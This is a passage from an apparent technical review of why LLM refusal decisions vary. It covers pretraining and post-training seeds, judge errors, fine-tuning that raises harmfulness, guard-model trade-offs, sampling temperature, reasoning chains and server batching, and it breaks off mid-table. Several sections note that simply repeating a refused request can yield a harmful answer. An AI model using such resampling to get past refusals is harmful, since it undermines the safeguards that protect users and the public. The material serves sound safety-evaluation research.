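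Complete reversals, in which one model answered a prompt at least nine times in ten and another at most one time in ten, were rare. Chang and colleagues found one in 240,825 comparisons among models that shared a pretraining run. Between runs on the same data, reversals made up about 0.2% of comparisons, or roughly seven of the 3,211 prompts for each pair of models. Most disagreements between runs are therefore smaller differences in how likely the models are to refuse.

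For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could also estimate how much of the agreement arose because some prompts are hard or easy for every model. After they subtracted this, the correlation between different runs on the same data fell to about 0.42, while models from the same run still agreed closely.

What remains is distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues matched one model from each of the 75 runs to the most similar of 75 models with the other post-training seed. The match came from the same run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. The same method identified the training data of a new run only 48% of the time.

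The pretraining run also affects how often a model refuses overall. On the adversarial prompts, the choice of data explained 49% of the variance in models' average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run 32% and the post-training seed 19%. On benign prompts, which come largely from tests of over-refusal, the pretraining run explained 72% and the data 12%. A developer who compares two datasets by training one model on each could easily mistake a lucky run for better data. Chang and colleagues simulated such comparisons on the adversarial prompts, and 23.4% reversed the ranking obtained by averaging all six models trained on each dataset.

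Running more post-training seeds on one base model reduces the typical error only a little, from 3.44 percentage points to 2.93 with four seeds. Three pretraining runs with one post-training seed each reduce it to 1.99.

### Judge errors and model size

WildGuard's mistakes were nearly all missed refusals. In an audit of 400 replies to adversarial prompts, it identified 98% of the real non-refusals, but only 53% of the replies it labelled as non-refusals were labelled correctly. In an earlier audit of all kinds of prompt, its weighted accuracy was 88%, slightly below the 90% that Chang and colleagues had predicted. The missed refusals make the mean in the rough estimate above much too high.

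The correlations are less sensitive to a judge that always errs in the same direction, and correcting for the judge's error rate barely changed them. But the judge might have exaggerated the agreement between models that share a pretraining run, because these models often write almost the same reply, and a judge that misreads one is likely to misread the other. The authors checked this by labeling 1,200 replies themselves. By those labels, the correlation was 0.635 between models that shared a run and 0.479 between models that did not. Both figures are low because they are based on three replies per prompt and are not corrected for noise.

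The human labels give a difference of 0.156, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294, which confirms its direction but leaves its size uncertain. The two labellers, both authors, disagreed on 332 replies and settled these by discussion. The final label more often matched that of the author who had registered the study's prediction. This could have biased the result, but the two authors' original labels, taken separately, also give differences of 0.144 and 0.124.

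Two other checks gave similar results. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, twelve models from one dataset had correlations of 0.986 within a run and 0.839 between runs. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with examples from other public collections, the difference between the within-run and between-run correlations was 0.178, versus 0.175 with the original examples.

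It is much harder to say whether the result holds for large models. Correlations between runs on the same data were 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion. The smallest models seldom refused adversarial prompts, and such a narrow range of rates lowers a correlation, so the higher figure at one billion may not mean that runs agree more as models grow. Repeating the experiment at a larger scale would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each of ten pretraining runs at seven billion parameters took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Commercial models are larger still and go through far more post-training, which might make different runs more or less alike.

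### Differences that appear in later training

Chang and colleagues stopped before the reinforcement-learning stages of the recipe they followed. Those stages could matter, because further training can separate models that initially behave alike. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) demonstrated this in *Similar Models Learn Differently* with six copies of a partly trained billion-parameter model. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for its last 500 million tokens, about 1% of its pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety text that described harmful situations and criticised unsafe replies. They then gave all six identical post-training, repeated with three seeds.

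After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. The researchers then tried two kinds of further training on these fine-tuned models, neither aimed at refusals. Direct preference optimization on a general collection of preferred and rejected answers reduced refusal of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, starting from the same fine-tuned models, taught both copies the arithmetic equally well but reduced refusal by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy.

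When Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders, the copy trained on the safety text last kept more of its refusals on all three tests. The effect shrank as the final 500 million tokens became a smaller part of pretraining, from 9.1 points for a model previously trained on 49 billion tokens to about 0.5 points for one previously trained on four trillion, which is closer to current practice. The copy trained on the safety text last also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on capability tests.

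The researchers deliberately varied the data between the copies in this experiment, not the seed. The copies' divergence is still relevant to seeds because two models can seem nearly equivalent after one stage of training and differ after the next, even if a developer treats them identically. However, Lu and colleagues measured average refusal rates, and a difference between pretraining runs might grow or shrink differently for individual requests. The post-training seeds had little effect on these averages. The drop in refusals under preference optimization had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.8 points for the web copy and 0.1 for the safety copy.

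Seeds can have a larger effect when users fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes fine-tuning a Llama model and a Mistral model with seven billion parameters on two collections of ordinary instructions, neither of which contained questions about safety. The Llama model's harmfulness score, the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled, ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

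Part of that difference came from sampling the replies at temperature 0.7, which alone could produce a standard deviation of up to two percentage points for a score near 0.78 on 440 requests. The difference was also the widest among two models, two datasets and five lengths of training, so the typical effect of a fine-tuning seed is probably well below nine points. All the fine-tuned models were much more harmful than the models they started from, so fine-tuning itself mattered more than the seed.

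### Separate safety filters

The separate filters that many products use also depend on a training seed. Gomez and colleagues studied this in 2024 with toxicity classifiers of a kind that was then in wide use. They retrained a 355-million-parameter language model 40 times on 4,601 labelled statements, using a published classifier as the reference model, and kept 35 of the resulting classifiers. They then ran these on four collections of toxic and harmless statements. The classifiers were not unanimous on 34.2% of the statements. Any two of them disagreed on only 8.3% on average, because typically about five classifiers disagreed with the other thirty on a contested statement.

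A second experiment used a smaller language model and 100,000 training statements. Gomez and colleagues kept 16 of 20 classifiers and found conflicts on 23.9% of statements, with a pairwise disagreement of 6.9%. The share of statements with conflicts was considerably lower than in the first experiment, partly because 16 classifiers have fewer chances to conflict than 35. On one of the four collections, the second group had slightly more pairwise disagreement than the first (8.5% against 8.4%) but conflicted on fewer statements (26.6% against 31.9%).

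Much of the test also used statements from collections the classifiers had not been trained on. The reference model correctly classified 83.4% of statements from the collection used to train the first group, but only 58% to 68% of those from the other three. Disagreement is to be expected when accuracy is that low. However, the first group also gave conflicting classifications for 28.6% of statements from its own training collection.

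Conflicts were more common for some subjects than for others. In the first group, about 35% of statements attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting verdicts, compared with about 30% of statements attacking women or men. The differences were larger in the second group, where the rate for racist statements was more than twice that for statements attacking women or men. The paper also reports rates of 38% for statements about race and 20% for statements about women or men, but it doesn't specify the group of classifiers, so the exact size of the gap is unclear. These categories describe the people a statement is about, who may not be the people whose posts a filter removes. Gomez and colleagues regard the unequal rates as discrimination under human-rights law.

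Gomez and colleagues found that the classifiers conflicted more often on statements that human labellers had disagreed about, but also conflicted on statements that the labellers had judged unanimously. They used two collections in which several people had labelled many of the statements. In one collection, some statements had only a single labeller and would count as unanimous, so the unanimous group probably includes some debatable statements. The other collection had at least eight labellers per statement. Unclear cases therefore explain part of the disagreement, and the rest comes from what each classifier happened to learn.

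Newer filters, often called guard models, are larger language models that label a request or reply as safe or unsafe. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 of them, including their own LLaDA-Guard, in *Safety Reconstructed*. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags. The last column of the table shows how many harmless prompts each model let through in a separate test of prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

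| Guard model | Average F1 score | Harmless prompts let through |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9 | 87.9% |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 77.0% |
| NemoGuard | 83.2 | 80.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 82.8 | 80.2% |
| Granite Guardian (5 billion parameters) | 82.3 | 73.3% |

LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard have almost the same average F1 score, but out of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound alarming, LLaDA-Guard would block about 121 and WildGuard about 230. Larger differences on individual tests also offset each other in the average, with WildGuard nearly six points ahead on one of the six F1 tests and LLaDA-Guard about seven points ahead on another. An operator who chose by average F1 score would have almost no reason to prefer either model, even though the choice would affect how often users with harmless questions are blocked.

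The models in this comparison differ in design and training data, so the comparison does not measure the effect of changing the seed. Lek and colleagues also used one fixed threshold for every model. Raising WildGuard's threshold would let more harmless prompts through, but WildGuard would also miss more unsafe ones.

### Which comparisons hold performance equal

The studies differ in how well they establish that their models are equally good.

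| Study | What differed between the models | Evidence of equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Gomez and colleagues | Fine-tuning seed | Training error within a stated tolerance |
| Lu and colleagues | Last 1% of pretraining text | Scores within about one point after supervised fine-tuning |
| Chang and colleagues | Pretraining and post-training seeds | Checks on base models, but no matching of refusal errors |
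| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | Fine-tuning seed | None beyond a shared recipe |
| Lek and colleagues | Design and training data | Similar average F1 scores |

Gomez and colleagues used the strictest filter, but it relied on training error, which is a weaker guide to performance on new statements. On new statements from the familiar collection, the retrained classifiers' accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 86.8%, so a platform that tested them all would have had some reason to prefer the most accurate one.

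Chang and colleagues' base models were close in general ability. Across the 25 datasets, runs on the same data had a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points in their average score on ten benchmarks. All repeated runs also passed a check on this average and on how well they predicted unseen text. But two base models with the same general ability can have different error rates after safety training. For one dataset, the published figures show how far apart the three pretraining runs were when averaged over four post-training seeds.

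| Pretraining run | Benign prompts refused | Plainly harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 24% |
| 2 | 28% | 29% |
| 3 | 32% | 27% |

Run 1 produced more cautious models than run 2, with 11 points more over-refusal and 5 points less compliance with harmful requests. Many developers would prefer one to the other. Runs 2 and 3 were within four points on both errors and would count as nearly equivalent under a tolerance of five points. Of the three pairs, however, these two runs agreed least about which adversarial prompts to refuse, with a correlation of 0.790, compared with 0.814 for runs 1 and 3 and 0.830 for runs 1 and 2. With only three runs, that order may be a coincidence, but similar error rates did not make runs 2 and 3 refuse the same prompts.

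## Random sampling of the answer

In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, randomly sampling words from the model's probabilities caused most of the disagreement between single replies. The effect of sampling on a particular request depends on the decision margin and the temperature.

### From a margin to a probability

Suppose a reply can start with only two words, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. The model gives each word a score, and the decision margin is the gap g between the two scores. The software divides the scores by the temperature T before it converts them to probabilities, so that

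probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

With a gap of 2 in favour of refusal, the model refuses with probability 0.88 at temperature 1, 0.95 at 0.7 and above 0.99 at 0.3. Five runs would contain both decisions 47% of the time at temperature 1, 24% at 0.7 and less than 1% at 0.3. The table gives the probability of refusal for three gaps.

| Gap in favour of refusal | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
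|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 2 | above 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 5 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Lowering the temperature makes the more likely choice even more likely. If the gap of 2 favours answering instead, the model refuses 12% of the time at temperature 1 and almost never at 0.3. A lower temperature therefore makes decisions more consistent but does not necessarily make the model more cautious, and the average refusal rate may barely change.

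*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) ran about 90 safety prompts repeatedly on four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and counted every unsafe or incoherent reply as a failure. The failure rate stayed about the same across temperatures for GPT-4o and two small open models. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, it fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose. That fall may have little to do with refusals, because 6.1% of the model's replies at temperature zero were gibberish.

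Real models can open a refusal in many ways. Suppose "I'm sorry" and "I can't" each have a probability of 0.3 and "Sure" has 0.4. At temperature 1 the model refuses 60% of the time, but at temperature zero it always picks "Sure", so every user gets the decision that the model makes less often when it samples.

### Why the opening matters

In post-training examples, replies that open with an apology are usually refusals. So once the software has picked "I'm sorry, but I", words that continue a refusal score far higher than words that would start an answer, and later random choices rarely reverse the decision.

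Random sampling can change how a model words a refusal without changing whether it refuses. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tested a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on harmful prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench. At temperature zero, 87 of the model's 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of its samples on refused prompts departed from the usual opening within four tokens, and about half of those switched to another known way of refusing. Overall, about 93% of the samples on refused prompts were still refusals.

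The model's tendency to refuse is also present before it generates the first word. In all seven models that the researchers tested, a simple classifier could predict from the internal state at the end of the prompt whether the temperature-zero reply would be a refusal. Given one refused and one answered prompt, it gave the refused prompt a higher refusal score more than 99% of the time. For most requests, then, the first word reflects this existing tendency, and random sampling has a substantial effect only where the tendency is weak.

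The first words of a reply are a poorer guide to whether some newer models are refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models mostly refuse with a fixed phrase (72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical), while newer models vary their wording and give reasons. Jordan compared a search for standard refusal phrases with the labels of two judges. The search counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals and the judges counted 20.9%, because this model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search counted fewer refusals than the judges did (7.0% compared with 11.5%), because this model phrases its refusals conversationally.

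### Twenty runs of the same request

The most detailed measurements of sampling and refusals come from Larsen's study, revised in October 2026. Larsen tested four open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. The requests included none of the text that attackers add to get past a model's training. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 20 configurations per model and 70,080 replies in all. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

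The table shows the share of requests with at least one flip. Each single-temperature column compares five runs, and the next column compares all twenty.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 runs | Replies that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
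| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |
| Mean | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% | 82.9% |

The flip rate rises with temperature, as the formula predicts, but by very different amounts across models. Llama's flip rate more than quadruples between temperature 0 and 1, while Qwen 3's barely changes above 0.3. Qwen 3 refused far more often than the other models and still had one of the highest flip rates, so a high refusal rate does not imply stable decisions. The flips at temperature 0 have causes other than random sampling, since the software makes no random choice there.

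Most requests were far from the boundary. More than half of all requests got the same label from Llama in all twenty runs, and across the four models the Safety Stability Index fell only from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. Stability was slightly higher for requests with obviously dangerous words such as "bomb" and slightly lower for requests of several sentences.

Instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable (an index below 0.8), compared with 22% of the 118 requests about hacking, 20% of the 30 about misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm. A benchmark with fewer copyright requests would probably have produced a much lower flip rate.

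The exact percentages for these categories are doubtful. Larsen does not say which model they describe, and together they imply at least 132 unstable requests, or 15% of the total, which is more than the highest overall share the study gives at this threshold, 14.3%. Still, the gap between copyright and the other categories is too wide for a modest error to remove.

### How many samples a test needs

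Most safety benchmarks run each prompt once. To find out how often a single run is misleading, Larsen drew smaller samples from Llama's replies and compared the most common label in each sample with the most common label in the full set. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, judged the replies in this part of the study. The table shows how often the two labels agreed.

| Replies sampled | All temperatures | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
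|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | full set | full set | full set | full set |
| 10 | 97.8% | | | | |
| 20 | full set | | | | |

To get above 97% agreement, a tester needs one reply at temperature zero or three at 0.3. Three replies are too few at 0.7 and above. A tester who mixes all four temperatures needs about ten replies.

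Single replies gave the minority decision 7.5% of the time, averaged over all requests. All of these errors came from the 32% of requests on which Llama's decision flipped at least once, according to the labels of the 70-billion-parameter judge. On those requests, a single reply gave the minority decision about 23% of the time.

The agreement figures are also somewhat too high. The stability index equals the chance that a randomly drawn reply matches the majority label, so the first row of the table is simply the average index. It therefore has the same upward bias when there are few runs, and the single-temperature columns use only five runs.

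A tester can learn which decision is more common by sampling ten answers to the same request, but this doesn't help a user who asks once and gets the less common decision.

### How much of the instability comes from labelling

Several of Larsen's checks reduce the headline figures. The first compares the two judges, Claude and Llama, on 35,005 replies from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But most of these replies were plain refusals, which are easy to label. Of the 6,869 replies that Claude labelled as partial or full compliance, the Llama judge gave the same label to only 47% and labelled 2,520 as refusals.

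Changing the judge changes the flip rate. For Llama 3.1, it was 27.3% with the Claude judge and 32% with the Llama judge. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the average flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the difference as judge error, since the filter also discards truly borderline replies and keeps any mistakes the judges share. No human labelled the replies, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate.

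A second check uses identical replies, for which any difference in labels must come from the judge, Claude. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and Claude labelled the replies inconsistently for nine of those requests. If Claude was equally inconsistent on the other requests, about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 apparent flips at temperature zero were false. Claude may well be more inconsistent on requests whose replies differ slightly, because those requests are more likely to be borderline. For Llama 3.1, the same calculation gives one or two false flips out of about 45. Across all temperatures, Claude gave different labels to the two replies in 3.61% of identical pairs from Qwen 2.5 and 0.44% of those from Llama 3.1. Larsen could not run this check on the other two models.

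The choice of labels has the largest effect. Counting partial answers as refusals cuts the average flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the original flips are only between a refusal and a partial answer. These changes may matter little to a user who gets nothing useful either way. The share of requests with an index below 0.8 also falls, from 10.2% to 4.8%, or to 5.3% if partial answers count as compliance instead.

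Larsen applied these checks separately. Combining them would probably lower the flip rate further but is unlikely to bring it near zero, because even among replies on which both judges agreed, one request in six flipped with three labels.

The study's scope is a more serious limitation. It used only requests that are harmful by the benchmark's standards, so it cannot show how often sampling causes a model to refuse a harmless request. All four models are also small and date from 2024 or 2025.

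### Sampling before the answer begins

The software also samples a reasoning model's chain of thought. Once the reasoning is written, the first word of the reply may be almost certain, even though the reasoning was partly random.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* samples the chain of thought and the answer separately. The researchers gave four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. At temperature 0.6, each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt, then five answers from each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full, specific compliance).

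If one reasoning chain always leads to a refusal and another always leads to full compliance, the scores vary widely across all the answers to the prompt but not at all within either chain, so the decision must have formed during the reasoning. If the decision formed only after the reasoning, the scores would vary as much within a chain as across all of them. The table shows the average standard deviation, a measure of spread, at each level.

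| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop would occur even if the reasoning had no influence, because a group of five answers tends to show less spread than a group of 25. For a prompt that the model answers 10% of the time at random, the expected standard deviation is about 0.28 with 25 answers and 0.17 with five. Group size could therefore explain much of the drop in Qwen3-8B, but it cannot explain the drop in GPT-OSS-20B, whose spread would still have been around 0.02.

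Individual prompts provide stronger evidence. One asked for a social media post in favour of banning surrogacy. GPT-OSS-20B complied almost fully after two of its five chains of thought and refused every time after the other three. Whether a user got the post depended almost entirely on which chain the software happened to sample.

The researchers then looked for the point in the reasoning where the decision forms. For each model, they chose 32 prompts on which the chains disagreed in this way, cut each chain after every sentence, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. The outcome was often settled after a single sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but it settled more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

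Small differences in the first sentence of the DeepSeek model's reasoning could determine whether it refused. One prompt asked for a hoax website meant to cause panic. When the first sentence included "the user is asking me", all 15 continuations ended in refusal. When it began with "I need to", the average compliance score was 0.60 or 0.77, depending on the rest of the sentence. The same openings had similar effects in the second DeepSeek model, which learned from the same larger model. An early random choice can therefore commit a reasoning model to refusing or complying, much as the first word of a reply does for an ordinary model.

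These contrasts come from prompts selected for their instability, and the two models compared sentence by sentence differ in size as well as training. GPT-OSS-20B made the most consistent decisions and is the only one of the four models whose developer trained it to reason about safety rules, but one model is not enough evidence that this training caused the consistency.

### Newer, larger and commercial models

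*Refusal-Gated Decoding* included newer models than Larsen's study, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The researchers ran 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts at temperature zero, then sampled each prompt ten times at higher temperatures. At temperature 2, which is higher than most products use, 91.9% of the samples on refused prompts were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal, so someone who repeats a refused request may get an answer. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept the fewest of its refusals, so greater size did not make decisions more stable here.

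For plainly harmful requests, the strongest commercial models look very stable. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 15 biology prompts that any careful model should refuse, running each prompt five times at temperature 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and four Claude models. But the Claude refusals all came from a filter on Anthropic's servers, so they are not evidence of how sampling affects the model itself.

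Other models refused some of the time, including Qwen3 Next 80B with 36 refusals out of 75 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 34. A model could reach such a total by always refusing certain prompts or by wavering on all of them. If a model treated each prompt the same way all five times, its total would be a multiple of five. Eleven of the 19 totals are not, so at least eleven models gave mixed decisions on at least one prompt. One or two of these mixed results could be counting errors, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases, and this method missed a few refusals in a separate check.

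For commercial models, sampling seems to matter more on harmless requests. Among the refused prompts that Jordan repeated, the share with mixed decisions was lowest for GPT-5.6 sol (1.9%) and highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (15.0%), with Opus 5 at 10.1%. Jordan used each provider's default settings, which may not be equally random. In another part of the study, two replies from GPT-5.6 sol to the same conversation were identical 23.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5 mini and less than 0.7% for every other model. GPT-5.6 sol's low share of mixed decisions may therefore reflect less random default sampling more than firmer decisions. That share also ranges from 1.1% to 29.1% under different rules for disputed replies.

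Jordan's count leaves out prompts that a model refused the first time and then answered in all four repeats, as well as prompts that it answered the first time but would sometimes refuse. The share of harmless requests that get mixed decisions from these models is therefore still unknown.

Commercial models can also vary when the temperature is zero. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Through OpenAI's API at temperature zero, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in November 2025 and 3 of 20 in February 2026, and gave a number in the rest. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on Anthropic's website but rated the claim 25 every time through the API. Hidden instructions or filters probably explain this difference. GPT-5.1 Chat's mixed decisions are harder to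 explain, since a temperature of zero should remove the random choice of words. However, the arithmetic on the server can still vary from run to run.

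## Batching requests on the server

Batching is one likely reason a hosted model can change its decision between runs even at temperature zero. A graphics processor would sit mostly idle if it served one user at a time, so servers process many users' requests together. Open-source serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang let requests join the batch as they arrive and leave it as they finish, so the batch size can change with every token. A user cannot see or control how many other requests are in the batch.

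The content of the other requests in a batch does not leak into the reply. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the calculation for each request uses only that request's own text. But the rest of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a widely cited post that the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates this with numbers that keep only three significant digits. Under that rule, the sum of 1230, 4 and 4 depends on where the brackets go:

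(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230 + 4 = 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) = 1230 + 8 = 1240

In the first line, 1234 rounds down to 1230 twice, so neither four affects the result. In the second, the fours first add up to 8, and 1238 rounds up to 1240. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in layer after layer.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes varying replies to changes in batch size, which change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. For a given batch, that order is fixed. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. A common explanation is instead that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. This can happen in training, but the lab argues that it does not happen when a model answers requests.

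The cause is the kernels, the low-level routines that run each operation on the GPU. When a batch is large, a kernel can keep every core busy by giving each one whole sums to compute. When a batch is small, there are fewer sums than cores, so the kernel splits each sum between cores and then combines the parts. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of four numbers for one request. In a batch of four requests, a single core computes a + b + c + d from left to right. If the request is alone, two cores compute a + b and c + d separately and the kernel adds the two results, which can give an answer that differs in its last digits.

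A server that received the same requests at the same moments would therefore give the same replies. In practice its load changes constantly, in ways that are effectively random to any one user. Not every change in batch size matters, since *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found some sizes that gave identical results. But a server can also alter the arithmetic without changing the batch size, for example by splitting a long prompt into chunks or reusing stored work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning.

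### From a rounding difference to a different decision

Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Suppose that for a borderline request the word that opens a refusal scores 20.07 and the word that opens an answer scores 20.06. The computer rounds these to 20.125 and 20, and the model refuses. If a different order of addition had produced 20.05 and 20.07, the scores would have rounded to 20 and 20.125, and the model would have answered.

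Ties close enough for batching to change the chosen token are uncommon. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared replies generated in batches of various sizes with a reference calculation that always added numbers in the same order. They tested five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and programming tasks, and counted steps only until the two replies diverged. The chosen token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of those steps. In four of the five models, the reference token was always among the three highest-scoring candidates in the batched run. This fits Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's finding that batching changed only tokens with small margins.

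Even a low rate makes a change likely somewhere in a long reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate on mathematics problems was 0.48%. If each token carried that risk independently, about 5% of replies would change within their first ten tokens and 62% within 200. Most changes would therefore come after the opening, which usually determines whether the reply is a refusal.

Replies to the same prompt can be identical for many tokens before they differ. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

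Once two replies differ by a token, they diverge quickly, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests alone and again on a busy server. Replies typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most had almost no further run of matching tokens. Chu and colleagues tracked the internal values that a model stores for each token. These stayed close to the reference until the first changed token, then jumped to at least twelve times their earlier distance from the reference, which suggests that small errors do not build up gradually until a token changes.

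A refusal flips this way if the near-tie falls at a word that commits the model to refusing or answering. Reasoning models have many more such words because the decision can form anywhere in a long chain of thought. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in a reasoning model's early tokens can change its chain of thought and its accuracy. The paper is about benchmark answers, but a chain of thought that diverges early could also end in a different refusal decision.

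### Kernels that fix the order

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order regardless of batch size. In the four-number example, it might always compute (a + b) + (c + d). With such kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The method also works above temperature zero if the server generates its random numbers from a seed attached to the request, which SGLang supports.

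Batch-invariant kernels are slower because no single order of addition suits every batch. A kernel that never splits a sum leaves cores idle when the batch is small, and one that always splits does unnecessary work when the batch is large. Thinking Machines Lab timed an eight-billion-parameter model writing 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM and 55 with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel reduced the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds, 62% more than the standard version.

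Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the two fastest versions of SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% longer on average, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond and colleagues found that the same mode reduced the number of tokens SGLang processed per second by 24% to 36%. Zhao and colleagues measured reductions of up to 74% with vLLM's batch-invariant mode on three much larger models.

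This slowdown affects every request in the batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together at 931 tokens per second. When one of them required a fixed order, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this by generating tokens with the fast kernels and checking them afterwards. It recalculates a block of recent tokens in a fixed-size batch, keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, and resumes from there. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through the check. The eleven-request test ran at 911 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues found the method slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request needs checking, and with one 30-billion-parameter model it discarded 45% of its tokens.

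Chu and colleagues reduce the checking by recalculating a token only when the decision margin, the gap between the two highest scores, is small. Their system made replies from Llama 3.1 8B fully repeatable while checking 19% of steps. It had to check about half the steps for a small reasoning model with many more near-ties.

Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix the batch size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. They also process each new prompt by itself. This method produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it wastes computation when the server has few requests, because most of the batch is then dummy tokens.

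The kernels' overhead may also fall. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving and calls their overhead "minimal". *Detent* (2026) reports batch-invariant serving at close to normal speed.

A deterministic mode does not guarantee identical results for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts alone and in batches, and checked whether the next-token scores matched bit for bit. The table shows how many of 296 comparisons matched. Vosti is their own system, and its computer-checked proof of determinism rests on stated assumptions about the compiler and hardware.

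| Serving program and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 177 | 70 |
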